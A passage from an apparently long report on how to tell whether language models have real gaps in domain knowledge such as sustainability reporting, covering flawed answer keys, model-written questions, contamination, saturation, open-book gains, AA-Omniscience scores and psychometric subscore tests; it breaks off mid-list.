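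Questions flagged this way should not be deleted automatically, especially in a domain benchmark. Truong and colleagues assume that a single ability underlies all the scores. If strong models have all learned an outdated reporting rule, a sound question about the new rule will look like a question with a wrong answer key. Deleting it would remove evidence of a real gap. An expert therefore has to check the flagged answer against the source, as with the disputed ESGenius questions.

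Some questions will remain in doubt even then. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, checks the question, the answer and the worked solution separately for faults. The audit sorts questions into verified, revised and uncertain groups, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). Makers of a domain benchmark could do the same and report scores on the verified group alone.

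Wrong answer keys can also hide gaps. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a score of 94% could come from a nearly perfect model or from one that fails some easy questions and happens to match some wrong keys. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks. They found that leading models of the time still made mistakes on simple tasks, including primary-school maths word problems. Errors in the original tests had obscured these failures.

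### Questions written by a model

Language models can write a domain benchmark in hours, but some of the questions will be unusable. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. The models produced 16,669 questions, and automatic checks removed 11% of them. Among the six models that wrote questions for every test, the rejection rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model.

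Asking the models for harder questions produced more faulty ones. The checks removed 8% of standard questions but 19% of those written to be adversarial. They removed 4% of the questions at the lowest of five difficulty levels and 20% at the highest. Instructions like the one for ESGenius, which called for "extremely challenging" questions, may therefore lower scores partly by producing more faulty questions.

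Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, the correlation between success on one question and success on the rest of the test. A good question has high discrimination because strong models answer it correctly more often than weak ones. Models with higher rejection rates tended to write questions with lower discrimination, but the correlation of −0.62 was not statistically significant. With only six models, it would need to reach about −0.81.

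A model's skill at answering questions only weakly predicted its skill at writing them (rank correlation 0.37), so choosing the highest-scoring model to write a benchmark doesn't guarantee good questions.

The model that writes the questions can also affect which models do well, but not always in the same direction. On the English computer science test, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions written by a GPT model than on other questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on questions written by Claude. Some models may write harder questions than others.

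People still need to read the questions after the automatic checks. Two raters reviewed a sample, and at least one found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 questions (3.4%) that both labelled. But the raters agreed poorly on whether questions were clear and whether the answer key was correct, so the true rate is uncertain. Benchmark makers should have specialists check the answer key against the source.

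### Correct answers that earn no credit

On one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, a model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program compared how they were written and scored the model's answer zero. Strict letter-matching and token limits probably lowered some models' scores on ESGenius in a similar way.

Prompts can cause a gap too. Zheng and colleagues told models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning. That may do little harm when a question asks for a fact, but it makes multi-step calculations much harder. If a finance test uses this prompt and the general test lets models reason first, the difference in scores will partly reflect the prompts.

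An unscored "Not sure" option, like the one in ESGenius, can also create an apparent gap if the general test has no such option. Reporting wrong answers, unreadable answers and "Not sure" separately would reveal the cause.

Sometimes a question refers to material that the model can't see. For example, one MMLU econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Most of the hard questions in FinExam-10K have the same fault. Benchmark makers can catch it by having a specialist attempt every question exactly as the model will see it.

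Answer options also help models a lot. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from medical questions and had another model judge the written answers. Average accuracy across 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing would account for only about 6 of these 31 points. Models may also recognise answers they can't recall, but some of the fall probably comes from questions that have several reasonable answers once the options are gone. A domain test with written answers will therefore produce much lower scores than a multiple-choice general test, even if the models know both subjects equally well.

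The best way to check whether the test is at fault is to give models the same questions in more than one format. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes how such a check can fail unnoticed. A program was supposed to relabel the answer options, but it stored the new labels where the scoring software didn't read them. As a result, every supposedly altered prompt on two benchmarks was identical to the original. Anyone relying on those results would have concluded that format made no difference. Comparing the prompts the models actually received would prevent this mistake.

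Impossible scores are another warning sign. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91% on MMLU's human sexuality questions but 43% on those without flaws. Removing the flawed questions can't cause this drop, because a model with so few mistakes would still get more than 85% of the rest right. The two scores must come from different sets of answers, and refusals or unreadable replies may explain the lower one.

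### Contamination raises general scores

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions. Popular general benchmarks are especially exposed because many websites copy them. Suppose a model would score 70% on both a general test and a new domain test without contamination, but it has memorised the answers to a third of the general questions. It will score 80% on the general test (a third plus 70% of the other two thirds) and 70% on the domain test. The ten-point gap exists because the general score is too high.

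Contamination creates relative gaps mainly when it affects some models more than others. If every model had memorised the same share of the questions, an expected score based on many models would already include the effect.

Memorisation is hard to measure without access to the training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about one time in four, although distinctive options can let a model infer a question it has never seen. These models' accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their scores.

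In the same study, every model scored 5 to 16 points lower on MedBullets, a newer set of medical questions, than on the older MedQA. The gap may mean that MedBullets is harder. It could also be a sign that MedQA had leaked into the models' training data, but MedBullets may have leaked too, because its questions have been appearing online since April 2022 and the models came out between 2024 and 2026.

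Wrong answer keys can also help reveal memorisation, since a model is unlikely to choose the same wrong answer as the key unless it has seen the key. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the flawed questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggested memorisation as the cause. But most of the flawed questions in those subjects have more than one correct answer, so a model could match the key without having memorised it. The comparison would be more convincing if the flawed questions included only those with plainly wrong keys.

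The fairest comparison uses new questions for both tests. If a model's score falls as much on new general questions as on new domain questions, the domain isn't the cause of the drop.

### Saturation hides differences between models

When several models score close to the maximum on a general test, the test can no longer show which is best. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) measured this saturation on 60 benchmarks. Its saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high.

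The index probably overstates the problem for large tests. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the team calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. If the top five models on such a test scored between 90% and 92%, the index would be 0.78, even though the usual standard error would show a clear difference between the first and the fifth.

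About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, but this is partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions.

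The index can also be high when the top scores are close together but far below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation if the models have not approached the test's ceiling, and they list noise and faults in the benchmark among its possible causes. A plateau in a domain benchmark therefore does not prove that models have stopped learning about the field.

A domain benchmark can seem more revealing than it is when models score near the maximum on the general benchmark. Suppose two models score 97% and 98% on MMLU but 60% and 80% on a hard finance test. The finance test has exposed a difference that MMLU missed, but a harder general test might have separated the models by the same 20 points. Before attributing the difference to finance knowledge, researchers should compare the models on a general test about as hard as the finance test.

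Models' written work on a saturated test may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model compared pairs of correct solutions to easy questions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well models would do on harder questions in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The average squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming every new model would match the average of earlier ones. However, the method did badly in some periods and underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. It also depends on seeing how a model reached its answer, which a single-letter reply doesn't show.

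## Is the model missing facts, or failing to use them?

A fair question with a correct answer key can show that a model got something wrong, but not why. The cause matters because supplying the source text helps a model that lacks a fact but may do little for one that reasons badly.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

IFRS S2 is the climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023. It requires banks to break down their financed emissions (mainly the emissions of the companies they lend to or invest in) by industry. The original text required banks to classify companies using the Global Industry Classification Standard. In December 2025, the board amended the standard to allow other classification systems.

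A model could give a wrong answer about which system a bank may use for any of these reasons:

1. It never learned the rule, perhaps because few documents in its training text mention it.
2. It learned the rule but can't recall it in response to this question.
3. It learned only the 2023 rule, which is now out of date.
4. It knows both versions and when the new one takes effect, but it reasons badly and applies the wrong one to the bank's financial year.

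A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these happened, so researchers need to ask further questions about the same fact.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Ask for the fact in several ways, and let the model reason first | The model fails every time |
| Not recalled | Ask for the fact in several ways, and let the model reason first | The model succeeds in some ways and fails in others |
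| Out of date | Ask about the old and new versions separately | The model gives the old answer to both |
| Bad reasoning | Supply the fact and ask again | The model still gets the answer wrong |

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) applies the first two of these distinctions to 4 million responses from 13 models. It classifies each fact by whether a model has stored it and whether the model can recall it directly, only after reasoning at length, or not at all. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark. Many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures of recall, which were especially common on rare facts and reverse questions. A reverse question starts from what is usually the answer. For example, a model might be able to say what IFRS S2 covers but not which standard covers climate disclosures.

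When models reasoned at length, they recalled some facts that they couldn't recall directly. If reasoning helps a model answer a question that needs only one fact, the model had probably already stored that fact. On a question that takes several steps, the improvement could just as well come from better reasoning.

### What an open-book gain measures

On ESGenius, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation scored about 64% closed-book and about 80% when each question came with its source passage. This gain of about 16 points doesn't show whether the model had never learned the facts, couldn't recall them or had learned an older version, because the passage fixes all three problems.

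The 16 points are also a net figure. The invented results below, for 100 questions, produce the same two scores:

| | Right open-book | Wrong open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 60 | 4 |
| Wrong closed-book | 20 | 16 |

Here the passage corrected 20 wrong answers but made 4 right answers wrong. Guessing also hides part of the passage's effect. If the model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 64% means it knows 52% of the answers, and a score of 80% means it knows 73%. The passage would then have supplied the answer to about 21% of the questions, rather than 16%.

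The remaining 20 points come from reading errors, reasoning errors and mistakes in the answer key. On ESGenius, they amount to just over 220 questions, few enough for specialists to check each one and sort them by cause.

He and colleagues conclude that supplying the text adds roughly 15 to 30 points. But the smallest Qwen2.5 model gained nothing, and some of the largest gains are suspect. QwQ gained 37 points and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 base model gained 31, but both had probably lost many closed-book points by failing to give a usable answer letter. The text may have helped them answer in the right format as well as choose the correct answer.

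He and colleagues also point out that small models given the passage can beat much larger models without it, and they take this as evidence that domain knowledge matters more than size. The comparison does show that access to the text helps, but it is weak evidence about size, because the larger models might have improved just as much with the same passages.

Open-book scores are a limited measure of what a model knows about a field because they partly test reading. Given the source passages for ESGenius questions, a good reader who knew nothing about sustainability could get many answers right by matching the options to the text.

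Two changes to the design would make the gain easier to interpret. Researchers could add a third condition, in which the model gets a passage on the same topic that doesn't contain the answer. Any improvement there would come from general context or a change in how the model replies, not from the missing fact. Researchers could also supply a rule and ask the model to apply it to a new case, as Tong and colleagues did when they added formulas to questions about financial statements. A model that still fails has a problem with reading or reasoning, provided the rule is all it needs.

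### Why models learn rare facts poorly

A few facts appear all over the internet, but most appear only a handful of times, and researchers call these rare facts the long tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took a set of factual questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more likely models were to answer correctly.

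Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Giving models retrieved documents made them less dependent on what the training data contained.

*CoLoTa* (2025) notes that Kandpal and colleagues found the link with document counts to be causal as well as correlational. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because rare facts are harder in other ways. A causal link also fits how training works. Each piece of text adjusts a model's parameters slightly, so a fact that appears thousands of times, in many wordings, leaves a much stronger trace than one that appears three times. Training on only a few wordings may also explain why a model can store a rare fact but fail to produce it when asked about it from another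 direction.

Much of a reporting standard is probably long-tail knowledge, since a clause may appear in little besides the standard itself and a few consultants' summaries. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research and describes persistent failures on rare, domain-specific, cultural and time-dependent knowledge, even though larger models do better on average. A new clause in one country's reporting rules could fall into all four categories.

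The 2026 results suggest that leading models store 95–98% of the facts in one benchmark but still fail on the rare ones. In 2022, the natural explanation for such failures was that the model had never learned the fact. If models now store these facts, better recall could close much of the gap without any new training text. It's uncertain whether this extends to reporting standards, because the details of a technical standard may be much rarer than the facts in that benchmark.

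A model that lacks rare knowledge can also look bad at reasoning. Most earlier studies tested whether models remember rare facts, whereas *CoLoTa* tests common-sense reasoning about obscure people and things. A model can't reason properly about something it knows nothing about, so a wrong answer could come from missing facts or poor reasoning. To tell which, researchers have to give the model the facts.

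### AA-Omniscience: facts across 42 topics

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test of stored facts. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, and has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without tools or source texts. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million British thermal units per short ton).

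A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Abstaining earns nothing, and neither does a partly correct answer, such as "25" for the coal coke question. The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

A model that is right with probability q gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, but it does include the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

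The index therefore combines how much a model can recall with how readily it guesses, which the table shows separately. The shares of wrong answers, the first, second and fourth index values, and Gemini's share of correct answers are approximate because they were calculated from other published figures. The last two models took a revised version of the test.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
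| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 |

GPT-5 gave more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but scored about 15 points lower because it guessed more. The share of correct answers is a better measure of missing facts than the score, but it is still imperfect because a cautious model may decline questions it would have got right.

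Scores have risen quickly. At launch, the best model answered 39% of the original questions correctly. Artificial Analysis later measured 57% for GPT-5.5, and its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard then listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the questions, but memorising all of them would have added only about 6 points to a score of 39%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the published questions and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, but Claude Fable 5.1 still gives the most correct answers.

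Different models led in different domains at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but seventh in science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model by domain.

Some of these rank changes may be small or due to chance. With 1,000 questions in a domain, an index near Claude 4.1 Opus's would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for the domain results. A model could also lead a domain by guessing less there rather than knowing more. The current leaderboard colours each domain separately, from its highest score to its lowest, so the colours can show rank changes but not whether every model is weak in a domain.

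Jackson and colleagues also compare the index with the company's general Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests, many of them on reasoning, coding and tool use. Llama 3.1 405B did much better on AA-Omniscience than its general reputation suggests, but mainly because it gave few wrong answers. gpt-oss-120b is more informative because it did well on the general index but answered about as few factual questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku. That fits its results on the Chinese exams, where it was strong in actuarial work and weak in accounting rules.

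HLE-Diamond, a newer general test revised from Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions, with separate scores for each. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% on knowledge. The eight-point gap in knowledge is larger than chance would usually produce, so a general test made up mostly of reasoning questions could miss such a difference. Both models may have scored lower on knowledge than on reasoning because the knowledge questions are harder.

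AA-Omniscience has some of the same weaknesses as other generated tests. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original questions, and the team used results from several labs' models to keep the test hard, which partly explains the low early scores. The questions are all in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the test is poorly suited to finding gaps in what models know about other countries' rules.

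### Rules that change

The amendments to IFRS S2 apply to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, but companies may adopt them earlier. In 2026, two banks could therefore correctly follow different versions of the standard. A question about what IFRS S2 requires has no single correct answer unless it names the version, or states the bank's financial year and whether the bank has adopted the amendments early.

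Jackson and colleagues build this kind of detail into their questions. They replaced a question about which case had addressed a point of contract law with one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and their software questions often specify a version number. They also estimated when the answer to each question first became public. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information from 2025, so the test barely measured knowledge of recent changes.

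A sustainability benchmark would be more useful if it recorded when each rule was published. Researchers could then compare each model's scores on rules published before and after its training text ends. A sharp drop on the newer rules would suggest outdated knowledge, as long as those questions weren't also harder.

A more direct test would use pairs of questions, one about the 2023 version of IFRS S2 and the other about the amended version. A model that gives the 2023 answer to both probably has outdated knowledge, while one that gets both wrong may never have learned either rule. A model might also answer both correctly but use the old rule when a question names no version. Such a model has the current fact, so putting the date in the prompt may be enough to fix the error.

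Naming an amendment could reveal that something changed, so the test should include pairs about clauses the amendment didn't change. Otherwise, a model could succeed by assuming that the answers in every pair differ.

Answer keys also go out of date. ESGenius appeared in June 2025, six months before the board amended IFRS S2, and it leaves new regulations and automatic updates to future work. A key that still contains the old rule will penalise models that know the amendment.

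### Completing sentences from a domain's own texts

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, avoid the format problems of base models by having them continue sentences from the field's own literature. The method needs neither human question-writers nor a language model to write the questions:

1. A program extracts about 300 key terms, such as "reinforcement learning", from the abstracts of papers in a field.
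2. It finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each term.
3. It lists the specialist words that are typical of those sentences, leaving out words that are common across the whole field.
4. It cuts each sentence off just before one of these words. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the missing word is "Replay".
5. The model ranks every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The score is the rank of the correct token, so 1 is the best possible result.

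The program makes 50 such prompts for each key term. If the missing word has several tokens, the program averages their ranks. To limit the effect of outliers, Sharma and colleagues discard the highest and lowest fifth of the ranks before calculating a model's average.

They checked the method in artificial intelligence research by comparing it with 281 prompts they made by hand from a textbook. Across six base models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because a model that is better at language in general would do better on both tests.

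Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which the team trained copies of Llama-2-7B on papers from different fields. Copies trained on fields close to artificial intelligence, such as computational linguistics, did better on the artificial intelligence prompts than copies trained on distant fields, such as materials science. Because the copies started out identical, the difference must come from the papers used to train them.

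Some prompts don't require specialist knowledge. One biology prompt ends with "the second law of", and a model could supply the missing word, "thermodynamic", without any knowledge of biology. Other prompts have several reasonable continuations. Sharma and colleagues argue that a knowledgeable model will rank all of these highly, so its average changes little.

They also present the method as a solution to contamination, because anyone can generate a new test from new text. That works only if the text is newer than the model's training data. Their own prompts came from a public collection of papers that developers can train on, so the exact sentences may be in some models' training data.

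For sustainability reporting, the program could use the standards and the guidance on them. Sentences from the 2023 and amended versions of IFRS S2 might show which version a model's predictions match better. But the team tested the method only on scientific papers and with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method also needs the model's full ranking of possible next tokens, which providers of closed models usually don't make available.

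Chat models generally ranked the correct words lower than their base models did. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a loss of domain knowledge, but they acknowledge that chat models are built for conversation, not for completing text. A chat model may still have the fact but be less likely to produce it when completing a sentence from a research paper. Asking for the same fact in an ordinary question would help distinguish the two explanations.

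## How can a hidden gap be tested for?

Correlations between models' scores can't reveal a gap that every model shares. To find one, researchers have to compare the models' scores with something else, such as people's scores or the models' own scores on a second domain test made the same way. A gap that only some models have is easier to find, because the other models provide the comparison.

### Comparing models with people

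Suppose that qualified people score 80% on both a general test and a domain test, while models average 85% on the general test and 65% on the domain test. The people's equal scores suggest that the two tests are about equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the models' drop. The relative gap is the models' drop minus the people's drop:

(85 − 65) − (80 − 80) = 20 points

If the people had scored only 70% on the domain test, harder questions would account for half of the models' drop, and the gap would be 10 points.

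This design also guards against faults in a benchmark that affect people and models alike. A wrong answer key lowers the score of anyone who knows the right answer. Few sustainability analysts would remember that one cell in a table about Fiji has no figure, so such questions would lower people's scores too.

The comparison assumes that the people are equally well qualified for both tests. A general test covers dozens of subjects, so specialists should answer only the questions in their own field. If sustainability analysts answered the whole general test and scored 60%, the formula would give a gap of 40 points instead of 20. The people must also work under the same conditions as the models. Letting them search the web only on the domain test would inflate the gap.

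Adversarial filtering is a more serious problem because it lowers models' scores more than people's. Comparing people and models on ESGenius would therefore exaggerate any gap, unless the general test had gone through the same filter. Contamination also exaggerates the gap if it raises models' scores on the general test but not the domain test.

Equal differences in percentage points can also reflect different changes in the number of errors. A fall in score from 95% to 85% triples the number of errors, while a fall from 55% to 45% raises it by about a fifth. The comparison is safest when people and models have similar scores.

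### Building a control test by the same procedure

Researchers who can't recruit enough professionals can build a control test in another field, using similar sources and the same question-writing instructions, filter and format. International accounting standards could be the control for sustainability reporting. The same foundation publishes both sets of standards in a similar style, but people have been writing about the accounting standards for much longer. If models scored 85% on accounting and 65% on sustainability, the difference would be less likely to come from how the questions were made.

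This design assumes that one procedure produces equally hard questions in both fields, which often isn't true. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) used a single procedure to make 480 questions about 116 occupations. A program took passages from the websites of regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations, and turned each into a six-option question. It rejected questions that three smaller models all answered correctly. Fifteen models then answered the rest without searching the web, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 62%.

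The leading models scored 78–80% on questions for healthcare practitioners, but only 44–46% on questions for people who install or repair equipment and 36–43% on questions for office staff. These differences look like shared gaps, but the questions' sources may not be comparable. One question for flight attendants is about boarding pay when passengers have to leave a delayed plane and board again, and it comes from a single airline's agreement with its staff. An attendant at another airline might not know the answer either, whereas a healthcare question may come from a guideline that hundreds of textbooks repeat.

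Results for single occupations are much weaker evidence because many occupations have only a few questions. GPT-5.4 got every question wrong for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens. But a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly will get three out of three wrong about 6% of the time. Across 100 occupations with three questions each, it would score zero on about six by chance.

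Web search raised the leading models' overall scores to 78–80%, so missing facts probably caused many of the errors. Yet for 14 of the 15 models, accuracy was at least as high on passages published after the model's training data ended as on older ones. Krishnan and colleagues treat this as evidence against memorisation, but it may also mean that some questions don't depend on the particular source, or that new documents often repeat old rules.

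*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) also describes tests for several fields of practice, all made by one procedure, and includes a warning that scores aren't directly comparable across fields. Its statistical analysis found that models' relative strengths differ by field. This is evidence that some models have gaps that others lack, but it doesn't show whether all the models are weak in a particular field. Giving both the domain test and its control to qualified people would help settle this, because their scores would show whether one test is harder.

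### Judging one model against the others

To find out whether a particular model is unusually weak in a domain, researchers can plot many models' domain scores against their general scores and fit a line. Suppose the line is

expected domain score = 0.9 × general score − 10

A model that scores 80% on the general test should then score 62% on the domain test. If it scores 52%, it is 10 points below expectation.

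Whether 10 points is a lot depends on the standard error of this deviation, which has three sources:

- The domain score is uncertain. With 200 questions, a score of 52% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.
- The general score is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.1.
- The line is uncertain, perhaps by 1 point if it is based on many models.

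Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.8 points here. The model is therefore 2.6 standard errors below expectation. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large, in either direction, about once in a hundred cases.

That is good evidence if the model was chosen in advance. But in a leaderboard of 100 models, about one will deviate this much by chance, so a search for the largest deviation needs a stricter threshold. The line should also be fitted without the model being tested, which would otherwise pull the line towards its own score.

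Fitting a straight line can create false gaps. On a hard domain test, weak models all score near the guessing level, so the relationship between general and domain scores is a curve that starts flat and then rises. A straight line passes above the models in the middle, so they all seem to have a gap. Fitting a curve avoids this problem.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same calculation to a single model at several points in its training. The researchers predicted the model's score on each unfamiliar test from its score on a familiar one, then checked whether the prediction errors on different unfamiliar tests were correlated.

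Researchers could test for a hidden gap by splitting the domain benchmark in half. If the models that score lower than their general benchmark results predict on one half also do so on the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers would also need to split the general benchmark and use a different half to predict scores on each half of the domain benchmark. Otherwise, a model that was lucky on the general benchmark would score lower than predicted on both halves of the domain benchmark.

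A deviation that appears in both halves still might not reflect a lack of knowledge. For instance, a model that often fails to give a readable answer letter would do badly on both. If the cause is ignorance of sustainability, the deviation should also appear on a sustainability test in another format, but not on a physics test in the same format. Freiesleben recommends setting out such expected relations before building a benchmark. He points out that it is much easier to give many more tests to the same models than to the same people.

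### Haberman's test

Even when the deviations are real, they may be so small that the general score is a better guide to domain ability than the domain test. This can happen because a general test usually has many more questions, so chance affects its score less.

Developers of human exams have the same problem with subscores, the separate marks for parts of an exam. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to decide whether subscores are worth reporting. For language models, it would compare two estimates of a model's true domain ability, meaning the score it would average over an endless supply of similar domain questions. One estimate uses only the domain score and the other uses only the general score. The better one accounts for more of the variation in true ability:

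- The domain score accounts for a share equal to its reliability.
- The general score accounts for a share equal to (true correlation)² × the reliability of the general score.

The true correlation is the one the two tests would have if chance didn't affect either score. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of it. For example, an observed correlation of 0.83 with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.95 implies a true correlation of about 0.95.

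The table uses the same two reliabilities, 0.80 for the domain test and 0.95 for the general test. The last column shows the result of combining the two scores in the best proportions.

| True correlation | General score alone | Domain score alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With these reliabilities, the general score and the domain score are equally good guides to domain ability when the true correlation is about 0.92. At 0.95, the general score is better, even if the general test has no questions on the domain. At 0.80, the domain score is clearly better.

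If a domain test does worse than the general test in this comparison, someone who can use only one score should use the general one, but adding the domain score can still be useful. In the first row, adding it to the general score raises the share from 0.86 to 0.91, which removes about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

Subscores on human exams often lose. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe an exam for future primary school teachers in the United States, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

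| Subject | Subject score alone | Total score alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. Sinharay and colleagues also report a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. In simulations, a subscore generally needed at least about 20 questions to pass, and the true correlation between subscores had to be below about 0.85.

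The module also illustrates the combined estimate with an imaginary candidate who gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. Her mathematics score alone gives an estimated true score of 13.1, and her total alone gives 18.3. The combined estimate is 14.4, closer to the first because the mathematics score is fairly reliable.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulated exams:

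value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability of the subscore − 0.67 × true correlation with the rest of the exam

A result above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. For the two cases in the first table, the equation gives 0.92 and 1.02, which agrees with Haberman's test. The equation is only approximate for a separate domain benchmark, because Feinberg and Wainer derived it for parts of a single exam.

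Of the 454 entries in the data behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, 363 report subscores, which are separate scores for subsets of the test. Many of these subscores would probably fail Haberman's test. Xie and colleagues found that a model's ability in most MMLU subjects is very close to its general ability. If the true correlation between the two is 0.99, a subject test would need a reliability above 0.93 to predict ability in that subject better than a general score with a reliability of 0.95.

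The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When models have similar general scores, those scores are less reliable and predict domain ability less well, so the domain test is more likely to be the better predictor. The same domain test could therefore be redundant for ranking thousands of varied models but useful for choosing among five similar ones. With few models, however, the reliabilities and the correlation are uncertain. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether a subscore's advantage could be due to chance.

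Like other methods based on correlation, Haberman's test can't detect a gap that is the same size in every model.

### Simulating a world without separate abilities

Another approach is to simulate the scores models would get if each had only one general ability, then compare the real scores with the simulated ones. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, did this for Humanity's Last Exam, which sorts its questions into eight subject areas. They analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 multiple-choice questions, then simulated hundreds of datasets of the same size in which any differences between subjects were due to chance.

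In the real data, questions from the same subject hardly clustered. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 3.1% on average in the simulated data. But the models' rankings changed more between subjects than they would if the models differed in only one ability. The median rank correlation between two subjects was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the simulations, and only 0.6% of simulated datasets had a lower value.

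These two results are hard to reconcile. The team also simulated models with separate abilities in different groups of subjects. A rank correlation of 0.43 was typical when those abilities had a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. But abilities that distinct should almost always have produced detectable clustering. One possible explanation is that many of the real models were very close in ability, so chance would reorder them more easily than the simulated models, whose abilities followed a bell curve.

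The clustering measure could also miss small differences between abilities. It detected separate abilities in 79% of simulations when their true correlation was 0.8, but in only about a third when it was 0.9. By Haberman's formula, at a correlation of 0.9, a domain test with a reliability of 0.80 would still estimate ability in the domain slightly better than a general score with a reliability of 0.95 (0.80 against 0.77). A domain test can therefore add useful information even when this kind of analysis finds no separate ability.

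### Two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar conflict in data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The study covers twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work:

- GDPval, from OpenAI, has professional tasks such as producing a legal brief.
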